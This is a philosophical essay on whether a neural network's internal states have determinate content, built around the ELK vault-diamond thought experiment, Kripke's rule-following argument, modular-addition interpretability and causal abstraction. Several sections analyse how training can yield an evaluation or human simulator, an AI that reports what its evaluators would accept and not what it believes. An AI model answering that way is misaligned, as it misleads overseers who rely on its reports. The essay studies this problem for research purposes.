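- The answer *y* is **honest** if and only if *P*<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y* | *s*) ≥ *P*<sub>A</sub>(*Y* = *y*′ | *s*) for every other value *y*′, where *P*<sub>A</sub> is the probability in the agent's own diagram.

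An honest answer is therefore the agent's best guess. An agent that thinks there is a 60% chance that the diamond is in the vault is honest if it says "yes", even if the diamond is gone.

An honest agent can be wrong because it lacks information or because it misunderstands the world. A football referee who decides on offside from linesmen's reports that are right 99% of the time will sometimes repeat the linesmen's mistakes. Those calls are honest but untrue, and nobody in that position could have done better. Another referee has linesmen who are never wrong, but believes that someone has bribed them and overrules a correct report. That call is also honest and untrue, but a referee who understood the world better would have got it right.

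*Spilling the Beans* (2025) reports on training language models to say whether their own previous answers were true, in the hope of making them more honest in general. The researchers collected questions that a model got wrong in ten attempts out of ten, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time, and assumed the model believed that answer. Most of the general gain in honesty disappeared when they trained the model to call the correct answer true and its own answer false, but much of it came back when they trained the model to call its own wrong answer true. Rewarding true reports can therefore teach a model to misreport its beliefs. However, the researchers had to infer those beliefs from repeated answers, and a model might also repeat an answer because it expects people to accept it.

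### When honesty and truthfulness coincide

A theorem about these diagrams gives two conditions that together guarantee that an agent's honest answers about *Y* are true:

1. The agent is in a position to guess *Y* correctly. Whatever it sees, one value of *Y* is objectively the most likely, and that value is almost certainly the true one.
2. The agent is capable enough. Its regret, meaning the expected score it loses compared with the best possible policy, stays below some threshold under every change to the environment in a wide class.

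The referee with fallible linesmen fails the first condition, and the suspicious referee fails the second. For an agent that meets both conditions, a policy is honest if and only if it is truthful.

The proof relies on an earlier result that an agent with regret of at most δ across all these changes must have a model of its environment whose probabilities are off by at most *C*δ, for some constant *C*. If what the agent sees makes the true value of *Y* certain, the agent gives that value a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ. When *C*δ is below one half, the true value is its best guess.

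The theorem holds for almost all environments that satisfy two further requirements. The best policy must depend on how the variables are distributed, and the agent's answer must affect only its score. A reporter answering questions about finished episodes could meet the second requirement, but not if its answers decide what the vault does next.

Developers can only reward answers that an evaluator takes to be true. If they could reward true answers to every question, they would have a good way to encourage honesty, since saying what you think is most likely true is the best way to earn such a reward.

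### When the evaluator makes predictable mistakes

Suppose the agent scores 1 when its answer matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. An agent that always gives the evaluator's best guess is an *evaluation simulator*. A human simulator is an evaluation simulator whose evaluator is a person.

An evaluator's mistake is *learnable* if, given what the agent can see, the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. Say the checkers tend to miss thefts that happen while the camera flickers. The agent sees a flicker and correctly estimates a 90% chance that the diamond is gone, but it also knows that the checkers say "still there" in 80% of such cases. Saying "still there" gets an average reward of 0.8, and saying "gone" gets 0.2.

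A second theorem assumes the same two requirements on the environment. It shows that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training, every agent that performs optimally in training is an evaluation simulator, and is dishonest. Random mistakes don't have this effect. If an evaluator presses the wrong button 5% of the time for no discernible reason, the true answer still earns 0.95 on average.

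Real training rarely finds the optimal policy, so a model may not learn every error in its training labels. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) cite earlier experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some of the weaker model's errors. They suggest that networks tend to fit simple patterns first, and that the truth can be a simpler pattern than the truth plus scattered mistakes. Systematic errors are harder to avoid because they can also follow simple patterns. For example, if evaluators like to hear that they are right, a model can earn a lot of reward by agreeing with them.

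Their method tells the model about the evaluator. In one experiment, they trained a small language model to judge whether a user had added two one-digit numbers correctly, and gave it some reward for agreeing with wrong sums. Each question came with a label stating how suggestible the evaluator was. They then tested the model with a label it had never seen, for an evaluator who was not suggestible at all. Its accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 51.5% for a model trained without labels, although in three of the nine training runs the model kept agreeing with wrong sums. For half of the range of suggestibility used in training, the true answer received more reward than agreement did, so the model did not have to extrapolate very far. The successful runs might also still have produced evaluation simulators, because a model that imitates whichever evaluator the label describes will give true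 answers if the label describes one that never errs.

### When the evaluator makes no mistakes in training

The flawless checkers of the 1,000 questions fall under a third theorem, which has four conditions:

- The training score depends on whether the answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the situations used for training.
- It does make mistakes in some other situation.
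- The training method is indifferent among all agents that perform optimally in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

Answers can be scored by whether they are most likely to be true or by whether they agree with the evaluator. As long as the evaluator is right, the same answers earn full marks under both rules. An agent that has an accurate model of the world and always aims to agree with the evaluator is therefore optimal in training under either rule. A training method that is indifferent between optimal agents may return this one, even though it gives the wrong answer when the evaluator is wrong.

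The theorem establishes a possibility without giving its probability, so an honest agent could still be the far more likely result. But it rules out certainty of that result for almost any realistic evaluator, because nobody has a verifier that is right in every possible situation. The remaining condition open to dispute is indifference.

### What the theorems take for granted

All three theorems assume that the agent's diagram and the true one contain the same variables. The agent therefore has one variable for the diamond's location and another for the checkers' verdict, so world content and verdict content are separate and determinate from the start. The dishonest agent in the last proof has correct beliefs about the diamond but bases its answers on the variable for the checkers' verdict.

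The theorem therefore establishes a limit on what training can guarantee about a model's answers. It cannot show that the model's internal states have indeterminate content, because its definition of honesty requires the agent to have definite beliefs. The developers' problem is that they cannot tell from the model's answers what those beliefs are.

The theorems also assume that a question refers unambiguously to one variable. But a network might interpret "Is the diamond in the vault?" as "Would the checkers say that it is?" When the camera replays old footage, this network answers "yes", which is its best guess about the question as it interprets it, so by that standard it is honest. Its outputs could match those of the dishonest simulator exactly, and the formal framework cannot describe the difference because it fixes in advance what the question is about. The claim that feedback on checkable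 cases leaves the content itself open needs a further argument that nothing except this feedback could settle it.

It is unclear how much goes wrong when an AI and the people questioning it do not share variables. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think a vapour called miasma causes flu, questioning an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real lies behind the pattern that people use the word for. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the AI should say there was no miasma, even though people would have inferred it. So one answer can be better than another even without a matching variable. But Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside as philosophical problems, and concentrate on questions whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew what was happening.

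Indifference is the least secure of the assumptions. A training method is indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either, so the condition is partly about the developers' ignorance. Any actual method will favour some agents over others, and it might favour the direct translator. A preference for simple reporters might help, because a translator needs only something like a dictionary, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts move away from ours, from solid objects to molecules to atoms to fields, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about favouring fast reporters, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. This advantage could also disappear if the training questions are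 easy for people to reason about.

### Training with access to the model's internals

A training method that examines the model's internals would drop the assumption that agents giving the same answers get the same score. Such agents may calculate their answers differently, and a score that depends on the calculation can be higher for one of them. Christiano and colleagues concluded that using information beyond behaviour "seems necessary".

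One of their ideas uses the order in which the predictor computes its results. The human simulator has to wait for the predicted video, which comes last, but the direct translator can read off the diamond's location earlier, so developers could penalise reporters that rely on late results. However, a bad reporter can sometimes finish first. For example, a robber might start by rigging the camera, planning to take the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that says "safe" as soon as *either* the diamond is certain to stay *or* people are certain to believe it has stayed will answer before the honest one.

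The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how 197 entries to a competition fared against objections like this. One entry asked for reporters whose answers change smoothly. Suppose a robber hides each theft by raising a screen in front of the camera, taking one second the first time and half as long on each later attempt, until on the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The human simulator reports nine thefts and then reports that the diamond is safe, although the tenth attempt hardly differs from the ninth. The direct translator reports all ten. However, a predictor might store its picture of the world as a list of sentences, where inserting "not" barely alters the predictor's state but greatly changes what it represents. An accurate translation would then change abruptly too. Objections of this sort refute the claim that the method always works, but they show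 only that such a predictor is possible, and real predictors may cause much less trouble.

Later researchers have trained models to report on their own workings. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), models report on signals such as the activations of individual neurons. The researchers know the true values and can change a signal to see whether the model's report changes with it, so checking the reports doesn't depend on an evaluator's opinion. But these reports are about vehicles, and they leave the content of the signals open. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) instead trains an observer to answer questions about a model, and checks its answers against samples of the model's behaviour. Such an observer can score perfectly by predicting the behaviour, regardless of what it can tell about the states that produce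 it.

A different approach stops using the evaluator's verdict as the target. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose recording most training text as reports that somebody made a claim. If the record is "author A wrote that X", the system must also assign a probability to "X is true", as one possible explanation of why A wrote it. A single fact can explain many separate reports and measurements, so they expect the system to learn about facts instead of just imitating what people say, though they treat this as an assumption to test by experiment. They also limit their claims of accuracy to statements with determinate truth-values, and accept that a network might hold beliefs it never puts into words. The wording "X is true" does not guarantee the intended meaning, which they think has to come from the whole pattern of evidence.

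Every method that rewards the right internal process requires somebody to know which process that is. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) regards interpretability as a possible way to distinguish models that behave alike, but treats showing that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial rule of thumb as an open problem. In the vault, developers who want to reward a reporter for reading the diamond variable must first find that variable. However many episodes they check, two candidates for it that have agreed so far could still differ in later episodes.

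## Whether finite training can fix one rule

Developers who cannot tell which of two candidates is the predictor's diamond variable may still assume that there is a right answer, and that more episodes or better tools would reveal it. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a sceptical argument against such assumptions, with the meaning of the plus sign as its main example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) quotes Paul Boghossian's remark that the argument does not rely on any facts about the thing that has the content, so if it works at all, it should work against anything with content, "whether it was mental or not".

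### Plus and quus

Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that they have always used "+" to mean a different function, *quus*:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

All their past answers fit quus as well as plus. If they meant quus and want to go on using "+" in the same way, they should now answer 5. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and doubts only that "+" meant plus. Most of us have added larger numbers, but there are always numbers larger than any we have dealt with, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those.

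The sceptic can also challenge the idea that we learned a general instruction rather than a list of answers. If we learned to add by counting out two heaps and then counting them together, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, so that it departs from ordinary counting for large heaps. *Kripke contra computationalism* (Feser 2012) presented the argument on a philosophy blog, where readers objected that anyone who knows Peano's axioms, from which mathematicians derive the rules of arithmetic, can rule out quus. Another reader suggested trying the argument again with a variant of the axioms, "Schmeano's axioms".

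Simplicity doesn't obviously help fix one rule either. Nobody has worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and Kripke thought any human measure would itself need interpreting. David Lewis, however, later appealed to a kind of naturalness that does not depend on us.

The sceptic allows the speaker a perfect memory and access to every fact about their own mind and behaviour that might bear on what they meant, so her argument does not rely on ignorance. If the speaker still can't find a fact that makes "+" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that no such fact exists. This would be indeterminacy rather than underdetermination, as with the warehouse clerk who never thought of weighing and sealing separately. If there was no fact about what "+" meant yesterday, there is also none about what it means today.

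Kripke called this result "insane and intolerable". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, he endorsed neither the sceptical argument nor the solution he found in Wittgenstein, which appeals to a community's agreement.

### Two conditions on an answer

Kripke sets two conditions on any fact that could refute the sceptic. The first, which the encyclopedia calls the *extensionality condition*, is that the fact must determine which uses of an expression are correct. If Jones means addition by "+", something must make 4 the correct answer to 2 + 2, 125 the correct answer to 68 + 57, and so on for every pair of numbers. Likewise, whatever gives "green" its meaning must pick out green things rather than "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue afterwards.

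The *normativity condition* is that the fact must show why Jones is justified in answering 125. Kripke held that what she means determines what she *should* say, not merely what she will say. Some philosophers think this implies that meanings impose obligations on speakers. Others, including Anandi Hattiangadi and Åsa Wikforss, reject this, and it seems possible to accept that "125" is correct without thinking that anyone is obliged to say it.

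We can leave this dispute about obligations aside for a network's internal states, because the extensionality condition is itself the requirement that a state have a determinate truth-condition. If nothing determines whether the vault state is true when the diamond is gone and the camera is replaying old footage, the state has no determinate content.

### What Jones would say

Many philosophers appeal to what Jones *would* say to explain what she means. On the simplest version of this view, reductive dispositionalism, she means addition by "+" because she is disposed to answer with the sum. The view is reductive because it aims to describe her dispositions without mentioning meaning. Kripke's sceptic raises three problems for it.

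One problem with the view that Jones means whatever function she is disposed to compute is that her dispositions are finite. Most numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to add them. A version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers fits all her dispositions. Another problem is error. Smith always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If he means whatever function he is disposed to compute, 28 is the right answer, because he is correctly computing a function other than addition. The last problem is normativity, since Jones's dispositions determine only what she would say, not what she should say.

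Simon Blackburn answered the finitude problem by comparing Jones to a glass. A fragile glass is disposed to break in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, although it would decay before it got there. Similarly, Jones might be disposed to give the sum for numbers she will never reach, because she would get it by repeating the procedures she already uses. The encyclopedia objects that using a procedure is already following a rule, so Blackburn is not entitled to assume that Jones uses one.

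Boghossian pointed out that we can imagine the glass on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass itself, but to imagine Jones adding the largest numbers, we might have to give her a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't mean she has the potential to be world champion now.

Jared Warren thinks that solving the finitude problem depends on solving the problem of error. On his proposal, Jones means addition if she is stably disposed to give the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations. A situation is normal if nothing, such as drink or exhaustion, is interfering with her general mental functioning. Her disposition is stable if the ratio of wrong sums to right ones tends towards zero as she answers more questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that Jones could have this disposition and still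 mean some quus-like function, in which case she would reliably give wrong answers in normal situations. To exclude this, Warren would have to add that in normal situations she means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

This reply is less decisive than it looks. Warren proposes that to mean addition is just to have the disposition, so he would deny that Jones could have it and mean something else. But we can still ask why the answers she gives with a clear head should count as correct, since Smith may forget to carry even when he is sober.

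Other philosophers, the non-reductionists, hold that Jones means addition but that this does not consist in any fact we could describe without mentioning meaning. Kripke called the idea desperate. He thought it left the state of meaning addition mysterious, and he could not see how any finite state could resist a quus-like interpretation. John McDowell replied that the puzzle depends on the mistaken assumption that whatever is in a person's mind needs interpreting before it can fit some things and not others. Boghossian, who is sympathetic to non-reductionism about mental content, argues from the finitude problem that if meanings are determinate, the non-semantic facts do not fix them. If this were also true of networks, two networks with the same weights and history could represent different things, and no measurement could reveal the difference. Non-reductionists don't have to accept this,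 and someone who hopes to learn what a network represents has a good reason not to.

### Machines that fall from the sky

Kripke discussed the question of what a machine is computing in a long footnote to his book and again in a 1984 lecture, where he spoke for himself rather than for Wittgenstein. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) is based on a transcript of the lecture. Kripke was criticising functionalism, one version of which compares mental states to the states of a program running on the brain.

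A program for multiplication is abstract and covers every pair of numbers, but a physical machine has limited storage, sometimes malfunctions and eventually breaks down. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product for numbers below *N* and zero otherwise, where *N* is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Everything a pocket calculator will ever do fits a program for nultiplication as well as it fits one for multiplication.

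Kripke argues that we can't show that a calculator multiplies by saying it would always give the product if it never malfunctioned, because malfunctioning is not a physical property. Burgess considers this last point the most crucial in the whole discussion. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, so we can't identify a malfunction until we know which program the machine is supposed to run. We can use physics to establish that a component has melted, but not that its melting is a malfunction, since some components, such as the fuse mentioned by a reader of Feser's post, are designed to melt.

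Another reader observed that a computer's "add" instruction doesn't always add. When a 32-bit register holds its largest value, adding 1 returns it to zero. This is a serious error in a program that counts money, but some programs for scrambling data rely on it. We normally decide whether such behavior is an error by asking what the designers or programmers intended. If the machine had fallen from the sky, as Kripke put it, there would be no such intentions to settle the question.

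In *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987), Edward Stabler defends the standard account of physical computation against this argument and maintains that the account is not circular. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, describes Stabler's example of a conductor that receives voltage pulses at one end and passes them on to the other. In normal conditions, physical laws guarantee that as many pulses come out as go in. Stabler concludes that the device computes the identity function, which returns whatever number it is given.

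Ramos-Díaz supposes that the conductor can carry at most ten pulses and gives no output if it receives more. People on Earth call it an identity device with a limited capacity, while people on another planet, who use a different mathematics, call it a flawless device for a function that returns *n* up to ten and 0 beyond that. The two groups agree about all its physical features. Ramos-Díaz concludes that physical facts can never determine which rule anything follows, and that human mathematical reasoning must therefore go beyond the physical.

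At most, the example shows that the facts *inside the device* leave the rule open, which doesn't support such a strong conclusion. Who built the device and what they use it for are also facts about the world. Ramos-Díaz would answer that the builders' brains are physical too, so the same question arises about them. But that is Kripke's original problem about people, and the conductor example doesn't make it any harder.

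### A network with 12,769 possible questions

Anyone with a copy of a trained network's weights can compute its dispositions, meaning its response to any input it accepts, including inputs that nobody will ever give it. Hardware faults are also easy to identify. Engineers wrote the code that combines weights and activations, so by their standard a chip has malfunctioned if its result differs from the one the code specifies. But no engineer chose the weights, so we can't use this standard to judge whether the function they produce is the right one.

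Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network small enough that we can know almost everything about what it does. It takes two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after dividing their sum by 113, which is called addition modulo 113. For 68 and 57 the right answer is 12, because 125 − 113 = 12. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a small relative of today's language models, on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs and tested it on the rest.

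The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the remaining pairs, which were used for testing. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. The early and late networks are a real example of two functions that agree on every training pair but differ elsewhere. Anyone with the weights can tell them apart by computing their answers to the test pairs. By the end of training, the average penalty on the test pairs was 0.00000024. A single wrong answer would have made it hundreds of times larger, so the network must have got them all right.

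Nanda and colleagues also worked out how the network finds its answers. It places each number on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* has the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network then uses standard trigonometric identities, such as

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

to find the position of *a* + *b*. Finally, it scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which has its highest value, 1, when *c* is the correct remainder.

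One of the network's frequencies is 14. On that circle, 68 is 48/113 of the way round and 57 is 7/113 of the way round. These add up to 55/113, the position of 12, so 12 scores 1. But 20 is right beside it at 54/113 and scores 0.998. The other frequencies separate 12 from 20. On the circle with frequency 35, 20 is almost opposite the sum and scores −0.99. The network combines the scores from five frequencies, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

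Interventions on the network confirmed this account. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, and removing all the other frequencies instead improved it slightly.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated these results. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes the addition algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, and found that a similar network multiplies modulo 113 by turning multiplication into addition. But networks don't all add the same way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) compares "clock" circuits, which add angles as described above, with "pizza" circuits, which average the two points on the circle. Earlier researchers had found both in one network. McCracken and colleagues argue that both circuits carry out the same abstract algorithm, in which each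 frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and the correct answer is the one that all the groups share. So we can't tell from a complete table of answers which circuit produced them, and whether two circuits count as the same algorithm depends on how much detail we include.

### What a complete table leaves open

If the sceptic suggests that this network computes something quus-like on untested pairs, we can test every pair. This removes the finitude problem, provided that we credit the network only with a function defined on those 12,769 pairs.

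The problem returns if we say that the network follows a rule for *all* whole numbers. Its answers also fit a rule that gives the remainder when both numbers are below 113 and gives 5 otherwise. We can't decide between these rules by testing the network on 200, because it has a separate input for each number from 0 to 112 and none for 200. It places its inputs using a learned list of 113 positions. It doesn't use the formula for the circles, which would give 200 the same position as 87. For the network to handle 200, someone would have to add another entry to the list and decide where to put it.

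We also can't tell from the table which answers are errors. Suppose that a second network gives the correct remainder for every pair except 68 and 57, for which it gives 5. We could trace exactly how it does this. Perhaps the circles alone would produce 12, but a few stray weights change the answer to 5. Nanda and colleagues found that their network first memorised its training data, then developed the general method, and only later lost the memorised part, so the stray weights might be left over from memorisation. That would make it natural to call 5 an error, but a network intended to compute the remainder with this one exception could have exactly the same weights. We therefore need a standard for calling 5 an error, and the obvious one is that the researchers wanted addition modulo 113 and trained the network accordingly. This leaves open whether their training gives the network's own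 states a standard of correctness or is only evidence of what the researchers hoped for.

This is the more serious problem for the vault. The predictor accepts too many combinations of video and plan to list, although researchers could compute how the vault state responds to any one of them. Even a full table of responses would show only which inputs activate the state, not which activations are mistakes. The entry for a run with replayed footage would be the same whether the state had world content or verdict content.

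Complete knowledge of a network's dispositions therefore doesn't determine its truth-conditions without some account of error. This conclusion is weaker than Kripke's sceptical one, because a list of responses leaves out how the network came to respond as it does and what its states are connected to in the world. Either of these might supply a standard for what counts as an error. Kripke's sceptic would question them too, but the list alone doesn't establish that her objections would succeed.

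### A test drawn from Kripke's challenge

Nobody can list a language model's responses to every possible input, so researchers have to judge it from samples. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, argue that a good score on any finite set of questions, however unfamiliar, does not show that a model has learned the rule that covers the remaining questions. They propose separate tests for abstraction, which means replacing particular numbers with variables to get a general formula, and recursion, which means repeatedly applying a procedure to its own output.

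To test abstraction, the researchers used 214 pairs of school arithmetic problems. In one pair, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, of which she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The other problem has the same structure but concerns a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks. The model had to write a formula for Janet's income, (*a* − *b* − *c*)*d*, and then apply its own formula to the laboratory. They also asked the model to solve the laboratory problem directly, and repeated the test with numbers on an extended scale.

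| Model | Solves the second problem directly | Applies its own formula | Applies its own formula, extended scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

The two models score almost the same when they answer directly, but the larger one is much better at using its own formula. Even when Qwen3-32B wrote a correct formula, as it did for 191 of the problems, it used it to reach the right answer 181 times with the original numbers but only 90 times on the extended scale.

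For recursion, the researchers gave each model a rule for adding two numbers column by column and asked it to write down every intermediate state before the sum. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of states. The model often did not carry out the rule it was given, but it may still have been adding by another method, just as clock and pizza circuits reach the same answers in different ways.

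These results are useful evidence about how far the models' abilities extend, but they don't bear directly on Kripke's argument. His sceptic accepts that the speaker answers 125 rather than 5, and asks what makes that answer correct. If a model added 35-digit numbers perfectly, she could redefine quus to differ from addition starting at 36 digits, and Barman and colleagues accept that no finite test would answer her. Failure doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule either, since a person who knows how to add may also lose their place in a 35-digit sum, and we call that a mistake in adding. The main tests also used ten openly available models from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

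In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to add numbers of up to 20 digits. With ordinary training, it got none of the sums right when the numbers were three or four digits longer. A second version was also given the column of each digit, though not how to add or carry, and it got 34.2% of the longer sums right. Both versions were trained on the same range of examples, so what a model does beyond its examples depends partly on how its designers present the numbers to it. A finite set of examples is compatible with many continuations, but a finished training run produces one set of weights, which determines how the model will respond to every input it can accept, though not which of those responses are correct.

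## Rival interpretations of the same network

A complete table of a network's responses doesn't show which of them are mistakes. It might help to interpret all of the network's internal states together, since an interpretation that fits one state may not fit the others. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that even this approach can't settle what anything refers to, because if one interpretation makes a whole theory true, so do many others.

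### Three objects and two predicates

A vault contains a diamond, a camera and a guard. Only the diamond is precious. The camera watches the diamond, and the guard watches the camera. A rival interpretation shifts every reference by one place. Whatever applied to the diamond now applies to the camera, whatever applied to the camera now applies to the guard, and whatever applied to the guard now applies to the diamond.

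| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the camera |
| "the camera" | the camera | the guard |
| "the guard" | the guard | the diamond |
| "is precious" | applies to the diamond | applies to the camera |
| "watches" | relates camera to diamond, guard to camera | relates guard to camera, diamond to guard |

"The camera watches the diamond" is true on the ordinary reading. It is also true on the permuted reading, because "watches" there relates the guard to the camera. "The diamond watches the guard" is false on both readings.

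Every other sentence also keeps its truth-value. A simple sentence is true if the object it names is among those its predicate applies to, and the permutation moves both in the same way. The truth-value of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth-values of its parts. The truth of "Something is precious" depends only on whether "precious" applies to anything. Three objects can be arranged in six ways, so the ordinary reading has five rivals. With ten objects, it would have 3,628,799.

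Sher points out in *The model-theoretic argument* that no permutation affects "something", "is identical to" or expressions of number, so "Exactly one thing is precious" is still about exactly one thing after any permutation.

The table covers only the actual situation. Putnam reinterpreted "a cat is on a mat" so that "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees, while the sentence keeps its truth-value in every possible world. If a truth-condition is a set of worlds, this reinterpretation changes what the sentence's parts refer to but not its truth-condition. World content and verdict content have different truth-values in worlds where the camera replays old footage, so this kind of reinterpretation can't turn one into the other.

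### Models that disagree

Putnam's model-theoretic argument produces conflicting readings. A model of a theory is a collection of objects, together with references for the theory's words, that makes every sentence of the theory true. According to the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, any theory in standard first-order logic that has a model also has one with no more objects than there are whole numbers. Set theory proves that some sets are uncountable, meaning that even an infinite list could not include all their members. Yet if set theory has any model, it has one in which "uncountable" applies to sets whose members could all be included in such a list.

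Models of a theory can also differ on any sentence the theory leaves open. If the theory is everything the checkers have correctly established about the vault, it leaves open where the diamond is while the camera replays old footage, so "The diamond is in the vault" is true in some models and false in others. Putnam concluded that no theory can determine what its words refer to, and that we should give up the idea that truth is correspondence to the world.

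Sher objects that models were the wrong tool for Putnam to use. Logicians developed models to find out which sentences follow from which. To do this, they hold the meanings of words such as "not" and "all" fixed and deliberately let the meanings of words such as "diamond" vary, so models unsurprisingly don't determine what "diamond" refers to. This is a good reason not to define reference using models, but a training process might search for a model in much this way even if nobody intended it to.

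### Cheap truth

Suppose we attach a translator to the vault's predictor, with a dictionary that links words to the predictor's states, and we somehow know that the translator always gives the answer the dictionary implies. This rules out the human simulator, which ignores what the predictor represents. Training then adjusts the dictionary until a teacher's answers are true under it. In logicians' terms, the teacher's answers are the theory, the predictor's states are the objects, and training searches for a model.

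It is easy to find some dictionary under which a given set of answers is true. The intended dictionary links "diamond" to the predictor's record of diamonds, but another might link it to the record of eggs and compensate in its other entries. If the teacher has made mistakes, a scrambled dictionary can even fit the teacher's answers better than the intended one, because it can make the mistaken answers true as well. When people translate between two languages, speakers of either language can object to a bad translation, but here only the teacher can.

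Asking more questions will rule out most scrambled dictionaries, since hardly any two kinds of thing behave exactly alike. But if the predictor contains a model of the people who view the footage, a dictionary could link "the diamond is in the vault" to the state the predictor uses to forecast whether they will say it is. A translator using this dictionary would accurately report one of the predictor's states, but it would always give the viewers' verdict.

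Another translator might work out what the teacher would say, then construct a dictionary that makes this answer true. Gödel's completeness theorem shows that every consistent set of first-order sentences has a model, and its proof shows how to build one. Insisting on a single dictionary for all questions and episodes could exclude this translator, but not the one that reports forecast verdicts, because its dictionary never changes. A network that only predicts video may not contain a model of the viewers, but a language model would probably predict human writing better if it had a model of what people are likely to say.

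A stronger requirement is that the dictionary fit how the predictor works. If the dictionary links a state to the diamond, that state should affect the rest of the computation as a record of the diamond would.

### Causal abstraction

Interpretability researchers have a formal version of this requirement, called causal abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of pictures and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one does. An obvious algorithm uses a variable *B*₁ for whether the first pair matches and a variable *B*₂ for whether the second does, then checks whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ are equal.

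Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that carries out this algorithm. It receives a number for each picture. One unit computes *x*₁ − *x*₂, another computes *x*₂ − *x*₁, and each outputs 0 if its result is negative. The two units have equal values exactly when the first two pictures match, so together they serve as *B*₁. Suppose only the second pair matches, so the network outputs "no". If we replace the values of those two units with their values from a run in which the first pair matches, the output changes to "yes". Setting *B*₁ to "match" changes the algorithm's output in the same way.

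An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some translation between them makes all such interventions agree. Let τ translate the network's states into the algorithm's, and let ω pair each intervention *i* on the network with one on the algorithm. The requirement is that, for every such *i*,

τ(network's state after *i*) = algorithm's state after ω(*i*).

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in separate units. Researchers therefore recode a layer's activations, expressing the same information in new coordinates, and then look for the variables there. They usually allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. In a network trained on the picture task, researchers found no groups of units that served as *B*₁ and *B*₂, but they found both variables after rotating the activations.

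### What unrestricted recoding allows

The definition doesn't require the recoding to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if researchers may use any one-to-one recoding of each layer, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

- It is possible to list the inputs one by one, as with sentences.
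- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some pattern of activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

The theorem covers the interventions researchers normally use, which give a variable a value it could take on some input. Because no layer loses information, each layer's activations determine the input. A complex enough recoding can therefore calculate the value an algorithm's variable would have for that input and store it in one coordinate. When researchers change this coordinate and reverse the recoding, the resulting activations must produce the output the algorithm would now give. The third condition guarantees that such activations exist.

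Under the theorem's conditions, a network can be mapped to any algorithm that gives the same outputs. Sutter and colleagues' summary, that any network can be mapped to any algorithm, slightly overstates this because it leaves out the fifth condition, which requires the outputs to match. The theorem therefore allows many accounts of *how* a network reaches its answers. If the vault's predictor meets the conditions, an algorithm with a variable for the diamond's location and one with a variable for the checkers' verdict are both abstractions of it, provided that both predict the same video as it does.

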